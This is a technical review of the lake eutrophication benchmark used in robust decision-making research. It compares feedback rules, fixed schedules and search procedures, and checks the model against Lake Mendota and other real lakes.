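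A rule has far fewer numbers to search than a schedule, and it also uses information that a schedule ignores. A comparison of this kind measures both effects together. If the search over 100 emissions stops too early, the schedules look worse than they are. *Using Direct Policy Search to Identify Robust Strategies* (2017), which compares rules with schedules for adapting to sea-level rise and storm surges, gives both the same objectives, constraints, uncertainties and search settings. Equal effort may still leave the search for schedules unfinished. Bartholomew and Kwakkel reduced this risk by checking that their much longer searches had converged, so their result is probably due mostly to feedback.

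The hypervolume doesn't measure how many lakes are saved. A policy can increase it by meeting the benefit standard in many scenarios while failing on phosphorus in most of them, and feedback rules can do this in a distinct way.

### Giving up on a lost lake

Under the rule worked out by hand above, the town emits 0.1 when the lake is clean, 0.01 when the pollution level is 0.2, and 0.1 again when it is 0.5. In effect, the town stops protecting the lake once it is dirty enough.

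A rule can score better by continuing to emit after a lake has tipped, because the benefit formula has no damage term and cutting emissions at that point loses benefit without improving reliability. Suppose a lake tips in year 20 and the town emits 0.1 in each of the remaining 80 years. Those years alone produce a benefit of 1.07, well above the minimum of 0.75 set by Bartholomew and Kwakkel. A rule can therefore get a high robustness score for benefit from lakes it has failed to protect.

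In Kwakkel's version, the formula would force the town to give up even if the scores didn't reward it. The cubic functions grow in both directions from their centres, and no radius can exceed 2. If the formula gives e at one phosphorus level, then at a level higher by d it must give at least

(d/2 − e^(1/3))³

provided that d/2 is larger than e^(1/3). A rule that emits a sustainable 0.0255 at a level of 0.2 must therefore emit the full 0.1 at every level above 1.72. The standard lake's polluted equilibrium is never below 1.92 with this inflow, so no such rule can show restraint there, whatever objectives the search uses. Anyone who wanted to add a damage term to this version would also have to change the formula or widen its ranges.

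Giving up too early is more dangerous. With centres at 0.25, emissions start to rise again when the pollution level reaches about 0.36. The town could still rescue the lake then, because the lake recovers from any level below 0.40 if the town holds emissions at 0.01. Under the rule, the point of no return drops to 0.37, so a lake at 0.38 tips even though it would recover with minimum emissions.

### Seven shapes of function

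The cubic function is one possible building block. Zatarain Salazar, Kwakkel and Witvliet (2024), in *Evaluating the choice of radial basis functions in multiobjective optimal control applications*, tested seven others to see whether the choice matters. (This study is separate from the comparison of search algorithms in the previous section.) All seven peak at their centre and fall away on both sides, but their shapes differ. The squared exponential is a smooth bell, while the plain exponential comes to a sharp point.

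Each rule combined three functions, following a guideline of two more functions than the rule has inputs. The team searched for a centre, a radius and a weight for each function, with the three weights adding up to one. For each shape, they ran the ε-NSGA-II algorithm from ten random starts, with 100,000 trials per start.

| Shape of function | Mean hypervolume | Share of combined best set | Median reliability |
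|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.472 | 54% | 19% |
| Modified squared exponential | 0.468 | 25% | 17% |
| Matérn 3/2 | 0.468 | 8% | 18% |
| Matérn 5/2 | 0.467 | none | 25% |
| Exponential | 0.466 | 8% | 18% |
| Inverse quadratic | 0.464 | none | 16% |
| Inverse multiquadric | 0.463 | 4% | 20% |

The best and worst hypervolumes differ by less than 2 per cent, and pairwise statistical tests showed no significant difference between shapes on any objective. The shares in the third column are much more uneven, but they are shares of a combined set of only 24 policies, so each policy counts for 4 per cent. The random start mattered more than the shape. For four of the shapes, one start in ten stalled at a clearly lower hypervolume, and for two others one start stalled until about 50,000 trials and then caught up. A single run of the search could therefore stall with almost any of the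 shapes.

The last column shows a median reliability of 16 to 25 per cent, so at least half the policies let the lake cross its critical pollution threshold in roughly the first quarter of the century. Their median benefits are between 0.68 and 0.76, compared with 0.50 for the rule that holds the lake at 0.20. Such policies belong in a Pareto-approximate set, but a town that wants a clean lake would have to discard most of the policies found.

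The rules differed even though their scores were nearly the same. Some cut emissions while the lake was still quite clean, some raised them at similar pollution levels, and some emitted the same amount whatever the state of the lake. Several raised emissions steeply after the tipping point, which Zatarain Salazar and colleagues attribute to the pursuit of economic benefit. The functions they used don't grow without limit as the cubic ones do, so this is better evidence that the scores themselves favor raising emissions once the lake has tipped.

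Zatarain Salazar and colleagues call this equifinality, meaning that different policies lead to the same result. They suggest that it comes from the simplicity of the lake, which has one input, one output and only two states to end up in. A more specific reason is that a simulation tests a rule only at the phosphorus levels the lake reaches. With centres at 0.35, the lake goes from 0 to 0.12 to 0.20 and stays there, so a rule that did something different above 0.25 would have exactly the same scores. The upper part of the rule therefore depends only on the function's shape and the random start. It begins to matter in a wetter or less resilient lake, where phosphorus does reach those levels. Two rules with equal scores in the reference scenario can therefore differ widely in robustness, so the town has to test them in other scenarios before choosing between them.

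The lake result doesn't carry over to harder problems. In the same study, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues designed rules for the Conowingo dam on the Susquehanna River in the eastern United States, which has to supply water to two cities and a nuclear plant, generate power and leave enough water in the river for fish. There, the mean hypervolume ranged from 0.15 for the exponential to 0.72 for the modified squared exponential. The researchers think the exponential's shape makes it worse at following demands that change over the year. The lake has no seasonal demands, so it is a poor test of which function to use elsewhere. The researchers note that they tried only one number of functions per rule, and that wider ranges for the centres and radii might have helped the weaker shapes.

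### Can anyone read the rule?

A farmer who has to cut fertiliser use will want to know why, and a parameter value, such as a radius of 0.5, doesn't explain it. *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* objects that the parameters of such functions have no physical meaning, and Zatarain Salazar and colleagues agree that this could keep people from adopting the method. Quinn and Reed were more hopeful in 2015, when they saw rules for the lake as a way to formalise triggers and signposts, the agreed warning levels at which a town changes its policy.

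For the lake, Quinn and Reed have the stronger argument. The rule has a single input, so the town can draw it as one curve and read the warning levels from it. With both centres at 0.35, the rule sets emissions at 0.027 when the pollution level is 0.20, at 0.016 when it is 0.225, and at the minimum from 0.24 upwards. A council could adopt those three settings without seeing the formula. The objection is stronger for a system of several reservoirs, where the release from each depends on the season and on the water stored in all of them, so no single curve shows the whole rule.

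### If the town can't measure or act so well

In the Workbench code, the rule receives the lake's exact phosphorus level every year and the town's response takes effect at once, which no real town can count on. A fixed schedule doesn't need any measurements, so these assumptions favour the rules in every comparison above. The rule with centres at 0.35 shows that how much they matter depends on what goes wrong with the measurement or the response.

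The rule tolerates inaccurate readings well. If every reading is 20 per cent too low, the town emits too much at first, but the rising phosphorus still shows in the readings and the lake settles at 0.25 instead of 0.20. With an inflow of 0.03 it settles at 0.285, only 0.05 below the level from which it could no longer recover under this rule. Much of the safety margin has gone, but the lake is still clean. Random errors do even less harm to the water. If readings are typically off by 0.02 in either direction, the phosphorus level strays by only about 0.01. These errors mainly affect the town's farms and factories, because emissions would change by more than 0.01 in roughly half of all years, and the inertia score would fall sharply.

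Old readings are much more dangerous. A delay can arise because the town acts on measurements from an earlier year or because its decisions take time to reach the water. With a one-year delay, pollution peaks at 0.28 and the lake recovers. With a two-year delay, it peaks at 0.36, close to the limit of 0.40. With a three-year delay, the town keeps emitting 0.1 because its figures still show a clean lake, and pollution crosses the critical level in year 12.

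The cautious rule, with centres at 0.25, still works with the three-year delay, and its peak is 0.35. Feedback can therefore be useful despite a delay, but the delay changes which rule the town should pick. A search run without the delay can select a rule that fails. Adding the delay to the simulation before the search would take only a few lines of code.

Even without any delay, the bolder rule requires the town to cut emissions by almost three quarters between the second and third years, from 0.097 to 0.026. Carpenter thought the same cut unrealistic for farm runoff. Bartholomew and Kwakkel also doubted that a real town could adjust its emissions every year, since changes take time to carry out, and they included a rule that acts only once every ten years.

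## Bringing robustness into the search itself

Most of the searches described so far scored each policy in a single lake and left other lakes for a later test. Such a search may discard a policy that is slightly worse in that one lake but much safer in others, and no later test can bring it back. Some researchers have therefore moved part or all of the testing into the search. (Figures without a named source are again the author's own calculations.)

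### Three ways to search

Many-objective robust decision making, which Kasprzyk and colleagues proposed in 2013, keeps the search and the test apart:

1. The analysts and the town agree on the model, the objectives, the available choices and the uncertain parameters.
2. An evolutionary algorithm searches for policies in one reference scenario.
3. The analysts test the resulting policies in a large sample of other scenarios and calculate robustness scores.
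4. Scenario discovery identifies the lakes in which the policies fail. The town then picks a policy or goes back to step 1 with a revised problem.

Watson and Kasprzyk added multi-scenario search in 2017. Analysts go through these steps once, pick a few scenarios in which the policies did badly, and repeat step 2 in each of them. Each search still uses only one scenario, but the analysts then pool the policies and test them all.

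Robust optimisation changes the search's goal to meeting each minimum standard in as many scenarios as possible. Suppose the analysts sample 50 scenarios. The computer runs each candidate policy in all 50. A policy that meets the reliability standard in 30 scenarios and the benefit standard in 20 scores 0.6 and 0.4, and the algorithm compares candidates on these scores. Testing one candidate takes as much computing as testing 50 in a reference search.

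*Comparing many-objective robust decision making and multi-objective robust optimization* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2018) was an early test of the two methods on the lake problem. Feedback rules found by searching under a reference scenario stayed reasonably robust in other scenarios, but fixed schedules did not. Robust optimisation worked for both types of policy but took a long time to run.

### Choosing scenarios that are troublesome and different

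Watson and Kasprzyk took their extra scenarios from the parameter ranges that scenario discovery had identified. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, objected that picking a few points from a range is subjective. They also wanted the scenarios to differ from one another, so they devised a two-step selection method and tested it on fixed schedules.

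In the first step they ran five random schedules through the same 500 scenarios and kept only the runs that fell in the worse half on all four objectives. This left 206 of the 2,500 runs. In the second step they rescaled the four scores to a common range and measured the distance between every pair of runs:

d = √(sum of the squared differences in the four scores)

They then looked for the group of four runs with the highest diversity,

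D = ½ · (smallest distance in the group) + ½ · (average distance in the group)

The smallest distance penalises groups that contain two near-duplicates, and the average favours widely spread groups. The computer checked all of the roughly 72 million possible groups.

Eker and Kwakkel searched for schedules in the reference scenario and in each of the four selected ones, kept those with a reliability above 80 per cent, and tested them in 1,000 scenarios. The selected scenarios produced a wider range of compromises than the reference scenario, and many of their schedules were more robust on every objective except peak phosphorus. But four scenarios drawn at random did about as well. Each group had one schedule in the better half on all four objectives when judged by the mean and spread of the scores, and two when judged by largest regret. The selected scenarios had a slightly higher success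 rate because they produced fewer schedules, 37 against 53 from the random ones, but Eker and Kwakkel found no significant advantage in the lake problem.

Part of the reason may be that two of the four conditions in the first step have little to do with the lake. A fixed schedule has the same inertia in every scenario, so the inertia condition only separates the five random schedules from one another. Benefit depends on the schedule and the discount factor, and schedules made of 100 random emissions all have similar averages. The benefit condition therefore mostly selects for low discount factors, and all four selected scenarios have discount factors in the lower half of the range. A filter based on reliability and peak phosphorus alone would better identify which lakes are difficult.

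### All three procedures on the same lake

Bartholomew and Kwakkel applied the three procedures to fixed schedules, yearly feedback rules, and rules that the town consults only once every ten years. The reference search used the standard lake. For the multi-scenario search, they used Eker and Kwakkel's method to choose four additional scenarios for each policy type. For robust optimisation, they used the same sample of 50 scenarios throughout the search and for every policy type. They then tested all the policies in the same 10,000 scenarios.

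The table gives two hypervolumes, one combining the four robustness scores from the 10,000 scenarios and the other the ordinary objectives in the reference scenario. The last column shows how many policies remained after Bartholomew and Kwakkel pooled the policies from all three procedures and removed any that another policy beat on robustness.

| Policy type | Procedure | Policies found | Robustness hypervolume | Reference hypervolume | Left after pooling |
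|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | reference search | 90 | 0.044 | 0.283 | 1 |
| | multi-scenario search | 291 | 0.064 | 0.268 | 25 |
| | robust optimisation | 7 | 0.058 | 0.053 | 7 |
| Ten-year rule | reference search | 48 | 0.010 | 0.348 | 2 |
| | multi-scenario search | 113 | 0.142 | 0.303 | 26 |
| | robust optimisation | 6 | 0.122 | 0.250 | 6 |
| Yearly rule | reference search | 110 | 0.153 | 0.361 | 6 |
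| | multi-scenario search | 209 | 0.216 | 0.325 | 58 |
| | robust optimisation | 22 | 0.190 | 0.237 | 22 |

Multi-scenario search has the highest robustness hypervolume for every policy type, yet robust optimisation was the only method whose policies all survived the pooling. Both can be true because hypervolume increases when a set covers a wider range, and the multi-scenario sets are 10 to 40 times larger. Bartholomew and Kwakkel point out this imbalance. They also found that the policies from robust optimisation often came close to the others on phosphorus and reliability while being clearly more robust on benefit, or came close on benefit while being clearly more robust on the other two. A fairer test for yearly rules would compare the hypervolume of the best 22 of the 209 multi-scenario policies with that of the 22 from robust optimisation.

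The amount of searching also differed between the methods. Bartholomew and Kwakkel merged results from 50 random starts for the reference search, 20 for the multi-scenario search and 10 for robust optimisation. For fixed schedules, a single reference search took 0.5 million scenario runs, a multi-scenario search 2.5 million and a robust optimisation 15 million. Across all random starts, the totals were 25 million, 50 million and 150 million.

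They recommend multi-scenario search for general use because it improves robustness with only moderately more computing. They would reserve robust optimisation for fixed schedules when robustness is clearly the top priority.

### Rules revised every ten years

A ten-year rule uses the same kind of formula as a yearly one, but the town measures the lake once a decade and emits the same amount every year until the next measurement. The long wait makes high initial emissions dangerous. A town that emits 0.1 a year into a clean standard lake pushes it past the critical level in year 7 but finds out only in year 10. A safe ten-year rule has to start lower. Emitting 0.05 a year leaves the standard lake at 0.33 after a decade, and it can recover from that level. Emitting 0.06 leaves it at 0.44, which is too high for it to recover if the town can't cut its emissions below 0.01.

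A rule that is safe in the standard lake can fail before its first review in another lake. With b at 0.30 instead of 0.42, a town that emits 0.05 a year loses the lake in year 7. This helps explain why the ten-year rules from the reference search have a robustness hypervolume of only 0.010, less than a quarter of the figure for fixed schedules. Bartholomew and Kwakkel conclude that more adaptive policies are more robust even when they come from a reference search, but their figures for ten-year rules don't support this.

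For a town that can act only once a decade, searching in several scenarios raises the figure from 0.010 to 0.142, close to the figure for yearly rules found by a reference search. No other policy type gains nearly as much, so the choice of search procedure matters far more for this town than for one that can act every year.

### How much 50 scenarios can tell

Ten-year rules broke the expected pattern in another way. Rules from multi-scenario search were more robust on phosphorus and reliability, while rules from robust optimisation were more robust on benefit. Bartholomew and Kwakkel think the 50 sampled scenarios probably led the search towards policies that exploit the lake too aggressively.

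If a policy would meet a standard in 60 per cent of all scenarios, its score in a random sample of 50 will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, compared with about half a point in a sample of 10,000. Latin hypercube sampling reduces the error somewhat, and comparing all policies in the same 50 scenarios removes some more, because an easy sample raises all their scores. But a search that tries hundreds of thousands of policies will still tend to favour those that happen to suit its 50 scenarios.

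Many of the 50 scenarios are also no help in telling good policies from bad ones. Natural inflow alone ruins the lake in about 23 per cent of the sampled ranges, so 11 or 12 of the 50 lakes probably fail whatever the town does. In an overlapping group of about 14, the discount factor is too low for any policy to reach the required benefit of 0.75.

Bartholomew and Kwakkel judged 50 scenarios sufficient for the lake because every policy from robust optimisation survived the pooling, though they warn that 50 may not be enough for other problems. A policy survives if no competing policy is better on all four scores, so survival doesn't show that the scores in the search were accurate. The ten-year rules suggest that some of them were too optimistic.

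The Kwakkel example code for robust optimisation uses only ten scenarios and stops after 1,000 trials, so anyone who starts from it should enlarge the sample. The code also has no benefit objective, so nothing discourages a rule under which the town always emits the minimum.

### Searching in lakes that nobody can save

Choosing difficult scenarios risks including some in which no policy can succeed, like five of the 12 that Bartholomew and Kwakkel added. In the one for fixed schedules, b is 0.135, q is 2.03 and mean inflow is 0.041. This lake can absorb only about 0.005 a year, and natural inflow alone is about eight times that. The lake crosses its critical level around year 4 even if the town emits nothing, so no policy can achieve a reliability much above 4 per cent.

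Two of the other scenarios were for ten-year rules and two for yearly rules. In a third scenario for yearly rules, the lake can absorb only 0.001 more than its natural inflow, so it is also lost if the rule has a minimum emission of 0.01, as in the Workbench code.

The published hypervolumes for ten-year rules show that the hopeless lakes contribute little. In the two added lakes that the town could save, the multi-scenario policies had more than eight times the hypervolume of the reference-search policies (0.194 against 0.023, and 0.235 against 0.027). In the two hopeless lakes, they had less than twice as much. A search in a hopeless lake can find policies that earn as much as possible from it or delay its collapse by emitting very little, but a town could write down either kind without a search.

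For this model, analysts can avoid the problem by first removing every scenario whose mean inflow exceeds M, the largest constant inflow the lake can take, and then looking for a diverse group. Eker and Kwakkel's four scenarios would all pass this check, although in two of them the town can safely emit only about 0.004 a year or less.

### The price of robustness

Bartholomew and Kwakkel re-evaluated the policies from all three procedures in the reference scenario to measure how much performance robust policies give up there. Robust optimisation produced policies with a lower hypervolume than the reference search did, by 81 per cent for fixed schedules, 28 per cent for ten-year rules and 34 per cent for yearly rules. The two researchers concluded that the loss is large and that the type of policy has no clear influence on it.

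Some of the loss comes from having few policies, since seven schedules can't cover as many compromises as 90, but this can't be the whole explanation, because six ten-year rules kept 72 per cent of their hypervolume. There is also direct evidence that many of the robust policies perform worse in the reference scenario. When Bartholomew and Kwakkel pooled the policies in that scenario, other policies beat five of the seven robust schedules and 18 of the 22 robust yearly rules on every objective where they differed.

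The smaller loss of hypervolume from multi-scenario search, from 0.283 to 0.268 for fixed schedules, is probably an artifact of the comparison. A town that searches in five scenarios still has the policies from the reference scenario, and adding policies to a set can't reduce its hypervolume. The comparison must have left out some of the reference policies or used a shorter reference search. The multi-scenario set has 291 schedules in the robustness comparison but only 200 in this one, which also suggests that some were left out.

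In one added scenario, the robust schedules did better than those from multi-scenario search, with a hypervolume of 0.454 against 0.284, even though multi-scenario search had optimized for that scenario. A converged search should do at least as well as seven policies designed for other conditions, so this one may not have converged. There may also be a data error, since the printed mean inflow for this scenario is 0.0039, which is outside the sampled range and identical to the standard deviation next to it.

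### One search across several lakes

Shavazipour, Kwakkel and Miettinen proposed a different way to combine scenarios in *Multi-scenario multi-objective robust optimization under deep uncertainty*. They took the reference scenario and Eker and Kwakkel's four, and treated each objective in each scenario as a separate objective, which makes 20. With so many objectives almost every policy is better than every other on something, so an evolutionary algorithm has little to select on. They therefore turned the problem into one number to minimise:

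max over i and p of w(i,p) · [f(i,p) − z(i,p)], plus a small multiple of the sum of the same terms

Here f(i,p) is the score on objective i in scenario p, expressed so that lower is better. The decision maker's target for that score is z(i,p), and w(i,p) puts the objectives on a common scale. Minimising the maximum improves whichever score is furthest from its target. Each set of targets leads to one policy, which is a fixed schedule, and the researchers used 50 sets to get 50 policies.

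In a test on 1,000 scenarios, the best of these schedules achieved a reliability above 95 per cent in 76.9 per cent of them. The best of the earlier schedules from Eker and Kwakkel and from Quinn and colleagues did so in 63.7 and 63.4 per cent. The researchers had also calculated the best possible reliability in each scenario and found that no policy could meet this standard in 231 of them, so 76.9 per cent is the maximum. But a town can reach that maximum simply by emitting as little as the model allows, which is 0.0001 a year. The result therefore shows that the earlier sets lacked the most cautious schedules, and is weak evidence that the new method finds better compromises.

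The search took less than six hours on a laptop. It used about 148,000 evaluations, each covering five scenarios, for a total of about 740,000 scenario runs. Every policy is guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal only if the solver finds the true minimum. That is hard to ensure because the solver follows slopes, and reliability and inertia are counts of years that usually stay the same when an emission changes slightly, so they often provide no slope to follow. When the researchers searched in the reference scenario alone, only 33 of the 50 schedules were distinct and unbeaten. They attribute such losses mainly to random variation in the inflows.

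Shavazipour and colleagues also concluded that the lake is ill-suited to measuring how much performance is lost by requiring robustness, because they saw no significant conflict between scenarios. The schedule with the highest benefit in one scenario had the highest in all of them. This is largely because, for fixed schedules, neither inertia nor benefit depends on how the lake behaves, and cutting any year's emission lowers phosphorus in every lake. The best timing of emissions can still differ between scenarios, but the main conflict is between benefit and clean water, and a thorough search in a single lake already explores that tradeoff. Feedback rules allow more conflict between scenarios, because different parts of the rule apply in different lakes.

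Shavazipour, Kwakkel and Miettinen later presented an interactive version of their method in *Let decision-makers direct the search for robust solutions* (2025). In a conference talk, *Interactive multi-scenario multi-objective robust optimization for decision-making under deep uncertainty* (2025), they demonstrated it on a different test problem, a water pollution problem in which a fishery and a city each decide how much of their waste to treat. The decision maker states the results they want in six scenarios, compares up to four policies, and revises these goals in the next round. Three rounds produced seven candidate policies, which the analysts tested in 10,000 scenarios. In the talk's abstract, the researchers call this problem the most suitable one for showing what must be given up to gain robustness.

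### Meeting each standard or all of them together

Bartholomew and Kwakkel's robust optimisation scores a policy on each standard separately, by the share of scenarios in which the policy meets it. A policy that earns enough benefit in half of the scenarios and keeps the lake clean only in the other half scores 0.5 on both standards, even though it never meets them together. Feedback rules can easily produce this pattern, since a town that gives up on a lost lake earns a high benefit there. Scoring policies by the share of scenarios in which they meet all the standards at once would reveal such rules, but a search that maximised only that share would no longer show the trade-offs between the objectives.

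*Metric Aggregation Divergence* (2026) shows how much the choice can matter. It reruns the selection from an archived set of lake policies, once with the published reliability measures and once with a joint rule that applies all thresholds together. The published selection leads to a feedback rule under which the town emits the minimum over 26.7 per cent of the range of lake levels, compared with 4.0 per cent under the joint selection. For fixed schedules, the joint selection leads to a plan that emits more than the published choice in 61 of the 100 years. In the last 20 years, that plan releases 0.833 in total, against 0.290 for the published choice, so much of the difference comes at the end of the simulation, when the model no longer counts most of the damage.

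### Plans with later decisions

A town can also make only the decisions it must make now, and prepare different plans for what it may learn later. Shavazipour and Stewart (2023) built a search around this idea in *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework*. The search looks for one initial decision that suits every scenario, and a follow-up decision for each scenario that might emerge at each later stage. It doesn't need probabilities for the scenarios.

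Shavazipour and Stewart applied the method to choosing an investment portfolio, not to the lake. A lake version might set emissions for the first decade and then branch according to the inflow and removal rate the town had observed. The number of branches grows quickly. Five possible scenarios at each of two reviews produce 25 paths, and four objectives on each path make 100 objectives. They therefore also tested a method that requires less computation, in which the planner looks only one review ahead, waits for the outcome and then plans again.

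To follow a feedback rule, the town needs to know only the current phosphorus level, but to follow a branching plan it must also work out which scenario it is in. That extra information can help, because a lake with a phosphorus level of 0.2 may be a healthy lake after a few years of heavy emissions or a weak one after years of low emissions, and the safe emission level differs between the two.

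## How far the model resembles real lakes and real pollution policy

Lake Mendota, in Madison, Wisconsin, is one of the most studied lakes in the world, and farmland covers most of its watershed. That makes it a good check on the one-equation lake. (Calculations for the standard lake are again the author's own.)

### Phosphorus in the soil and the mud

The benchmark tracks only the phosphorus in the water. *Eutrophication of aquatic ecosystems* (Carpenter, 2005) uses a model of Lake Mendota that also tracks phosphorus in the sediment and in the soil around the lake. Farmers add more phosphorus to the soil than their crops remove, so it builds up, and a small part of it washes into the lake each year.

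Recovery could take a thousand years under the best of circumstances, according to UW–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* (2005). The main reason is that the soil holds far more phosphorus than runs off each year. If a thousandth of the phosphorus in the soil washed out each year and nobody added more, half would remain after nearly 700 years. Carpenter also warned that the lake could shift to an extremely degraded state even if people stopped adding phosphorus immediately.

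In the benchmark, natural inflow does not depend on what the town did in earlier years. But around Lake Mendota, much of the phosphorus that will enter the lake over the coming decades is from fertiliser and manure that farmers have already spread. If a similar build-up raised the benchmark's natural inflow from 0.02 to 0.05, the standard lake would tip even if the town stopped emitting.

The benchmark also assumes that the sediment's store of phosphorus stays constant. In the models that Carpenter and colleagues published in 1999, by contrast, recycling depends on the size of that store. If recycling in the standard lake were proportional to the store, a one-fifth increase in the store would lower the sustainable emission from 0.026 to 0.018, so a policy that had been safe for decades would begin to pollute the lake. A lake that the benchmark treats as irreversibly polluted would recover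 once the store had shrunk by slightly more than a fifth, provided the town had stopped emitting.

A more detailed model of Lake Mendota indicates how long that wait might be. Paul Hanson's team built it from four decades of data and used it to simulate large cuts in phosphorus (UW–Madison, 2024). The sediment holds about a hundred times as much phosphorus as the water. With no phosphorus coming in from the land, surface phosphorus and water clarity left the eutrophic range after 10 to 15 years, but the deep water kept running out of oxygen in summer for about 95 years. With phosphorus inflow typical of a mesotrophic lake, water quality was still eutrophic after 120 years.

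Hanson's lake does recover, unlike the benchmark's, but how soon depends on which measure of water quality people care about. It also recovers faster than Carpenter's because the simulation removes the soil's contribution all at once. *Climate variability and cultural eutrophication at Walden Pond* cites sediment evidence of very slow recovery in a real lake, Crawford Lake in Ontario, where the effects of eutrophication lasted for centuries after the nutrient inputs had ended.

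### Plants, animals and rainfall

How green a lake is depends on more than phosphorus. The spiny water flea, a predator from Europe, turned up in Lake Mendota and neighbouring Lake Monona in 2009. It cut the biomass of *Daphnia pulicaria*, a tiny animal that eats algae, by 60 per cent, according to *Rapid evolution mitigates the ecological consequences of an invasive species*. With fewer grazers, a lake can have more algae at the same phosphorus level, but the benchmark would show no change.

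The feedbacks between plants and fish that Wagener described can also keep a shallow lake in one state or the other. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, notes that fish also stir up the mud as they search for food. In PCLake, the simulator that includes water plants, cutting the plants can shift a lake to the other state without any extra phosphorus. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* adds that earlier PCLake studies found that lakes less than four metres deep were the most likely to have two states. Lake Mendota is much deeper, averaging almost 13 metres.

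The benchmark also simplifies rainfall. A wet year can only do harm in the model, because it brings in phosphorus and leaves the removal rate unchanged. In a real lake, rain also flushes phosphorus out. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* links a sudden rise in algae in Lake Sanabria, Spain, to low rainfall, which slowed the renewal of the water and left more time for nutrients to recycle. Lake Mendota, by contrast, has improved rapidly in response to droughts. A benchmark that covered both lakes would have to let the removal rate, b, and natural inflow vary together.

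### Estimating a real threshold

Carpenter and Lathrop (2008), in *Probabilistic Estimate of a Threshold for Eutrophication*, tried to find Lake Mendota's thresholds from 30 years of phosphorus budgets. They fitted a standard model of lake phosphorus using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many sets of parameter values in proportion to how well each fits the data and prior assumptions. Each set implies either that the lake has no thresholds or that it is hysteretic, with an upper threshold for turning eutrophic and a lower one for clearing.

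The probability that the lake had no thresholds was only 3.4 per cent. But the estimates of the thresholds spread over a wide range of loads, with thick tails. Carpenter, Foley and Turner, in *Eutrophication Thresholds*, their final report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, called this result sobering because few lakes have better data. The two thresholds were also fairly close together, so a modest change in the load could reverse the lake's direction.

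The Lake Mendota results are good support for treating the lake's parameters as uncertain, as the benchmark does, but weaker support for the benchmark's choice of lake. Lake Mendota is probably hysteretic, because managers could reach its lower threshold by cutting the load, whereas every lake in the benchmark's usual ranges is irreversible. The 96.6 per cent probability that thresholds exist also depends on the fitted model, and doesn't account for the possibility that a different kind of model, with no recycling threshold, describes the lake better.

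Carpenter and Lathrop advised managers to set a target near or below the lowest load of the past 30 years, since a lower load reduces the risk of crossing the upper threshold and raises the chance of crossing the lower one. This reasoning holds even when nobody knows where the thresholds are.

### Do many lakes jump between two states?

Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, looked for two states, clear and turbid, in data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They first simulated lakes with and without two states to see how each would appear in the data. If there are two states, averaging over several years should separate the lakes into two groups but should not improve the fit of a single line relating algae to nutrients. If there is only one, averaging should improve the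 fit by removing yearly noise.

The real lakes behaved like the simulated lakes that have a single state. In the 99 lakes with enough data for five-year averages, phosphorus explained 83 per cent of the variation in algae when the data were averaged, compared with 70 per cent for single years, and no second group appeared.

This is strong evidence against the idea that plants and fish hold lakes in one of two states, so that lakes with the same phosphorus could be either clear or green. It is weaker evidence against the benchmark, where phosphorus itself jumps. A lake could jump from low to high phosphorus as more flowed in and still stay on Davidson's line, because the line relates algae to the phosphorus already in the water. Testing the benchmark's threshold would require comparing phosphorus in the water with the load flowing in. The lack of two groups is some evidence against the threshold,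 but if lakes have different thresholds, two groups could look like one.

Soranno, Hanly and colleagues (2025), in *Abrupt changes in algal biomass of thousands of US lakes*, used satellite estimates of algae in 24,452 lakes from 1985 to 2018. Abrupt changes were common but mostly temporary, so a sudden increase in algae in one year is poor evidence that a lake has tipped. Climate affected algae in about a third of the lakes, and only 13 per cent of those, or about 4.5 per cent of all the lakes, showed the nonlinear behaviour that a lasting shift requires. However, the study tested the effects of climate rather than phosphorus loads, and 34 years is short compared with the time lake mud takes to fill with phosphorus.

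There is other evidence that particular lakes have shifted suddenly. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, describes a sediment record in which a lake flickered between clear and turbid water for years before it became permanently turbid. It also describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake until its food web changed abruptly. The experiment is direct evidence of a threshold, though not of one caused by phosphorus.

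O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined long plankton records from nine lakes. They checked each of the 18 series for an abrupt change over time, a matching break in the response to temperature and nutrients, and two distinct groups of plankton densities. Four series met all three criteria, including the one for algae in Lake Washington. Neither series from Lake Mendota did, although its animal plankton changed abruptly.

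Lake Washington is also one of Schindler's examples of recovery after a cut in phosphorus, so a lake can have a sharp transition and still recover. Davidson and colleagues note that shallow lakes usually recover gradually. Unlike these lakes, the benchmark's standard lake would have stayed polluted. The evidence suggests that irreversible lakes exist but are a minority, and that the benchmark represents a bad case rather than a typical one.

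### What the policy side leaves out

In the benchmark, a single town decides how much pollution to release, and the water responds within a year. In their 1999 paper, Carpenter and colleagues simulated lakes where pollution depended on many people's choices. In one model, farmers chose between phosphorus-intensive and phosphorus-conserving methods according to prices and the regulations they expected. In another, voters elected a board of "environmentalists" and "individualists", who favoured slightly higher emissions. While the water was clean, support for the individualists grew and phosphorus built up in the mud, until a large random inflow set off an outbreak. Changing the election rules affected how often outbreaks happened but never prevented them.

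Outbreaks can happen even when a manager knows the lake perfectly and controls every farm. In the paper's example, expected net benefits are highest when 55 per cent of farms use phosphorus-intensive methods, but a second, polluted state exists once the share passes 35 per cent. At 55 per cent, the typical random variation in the load is more than half the size of the disturbance needed to push the lake into that state, so the lake will tip sooner or later. The manager accepts this because the lake in this example eventually recovers, a choice that a benchmark without recovery can't represent.

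The benchmark also does not let the town pay for restoration. Carpenter's 2005 suggestions for Lake Mendota included wider buffers along streams, restored wetlands, better manure storage and an end to imports of phosphorus fertiliser. These measures cost money now and lower the inflow slowly. Madison had restricted phosphorus in lawn products in 2004. That restriction, together with farmers' nutrient plans and smaller feed supplements for cattle, slowed the build-up of phosphorus in the watershed but had not stopped it by 2007.

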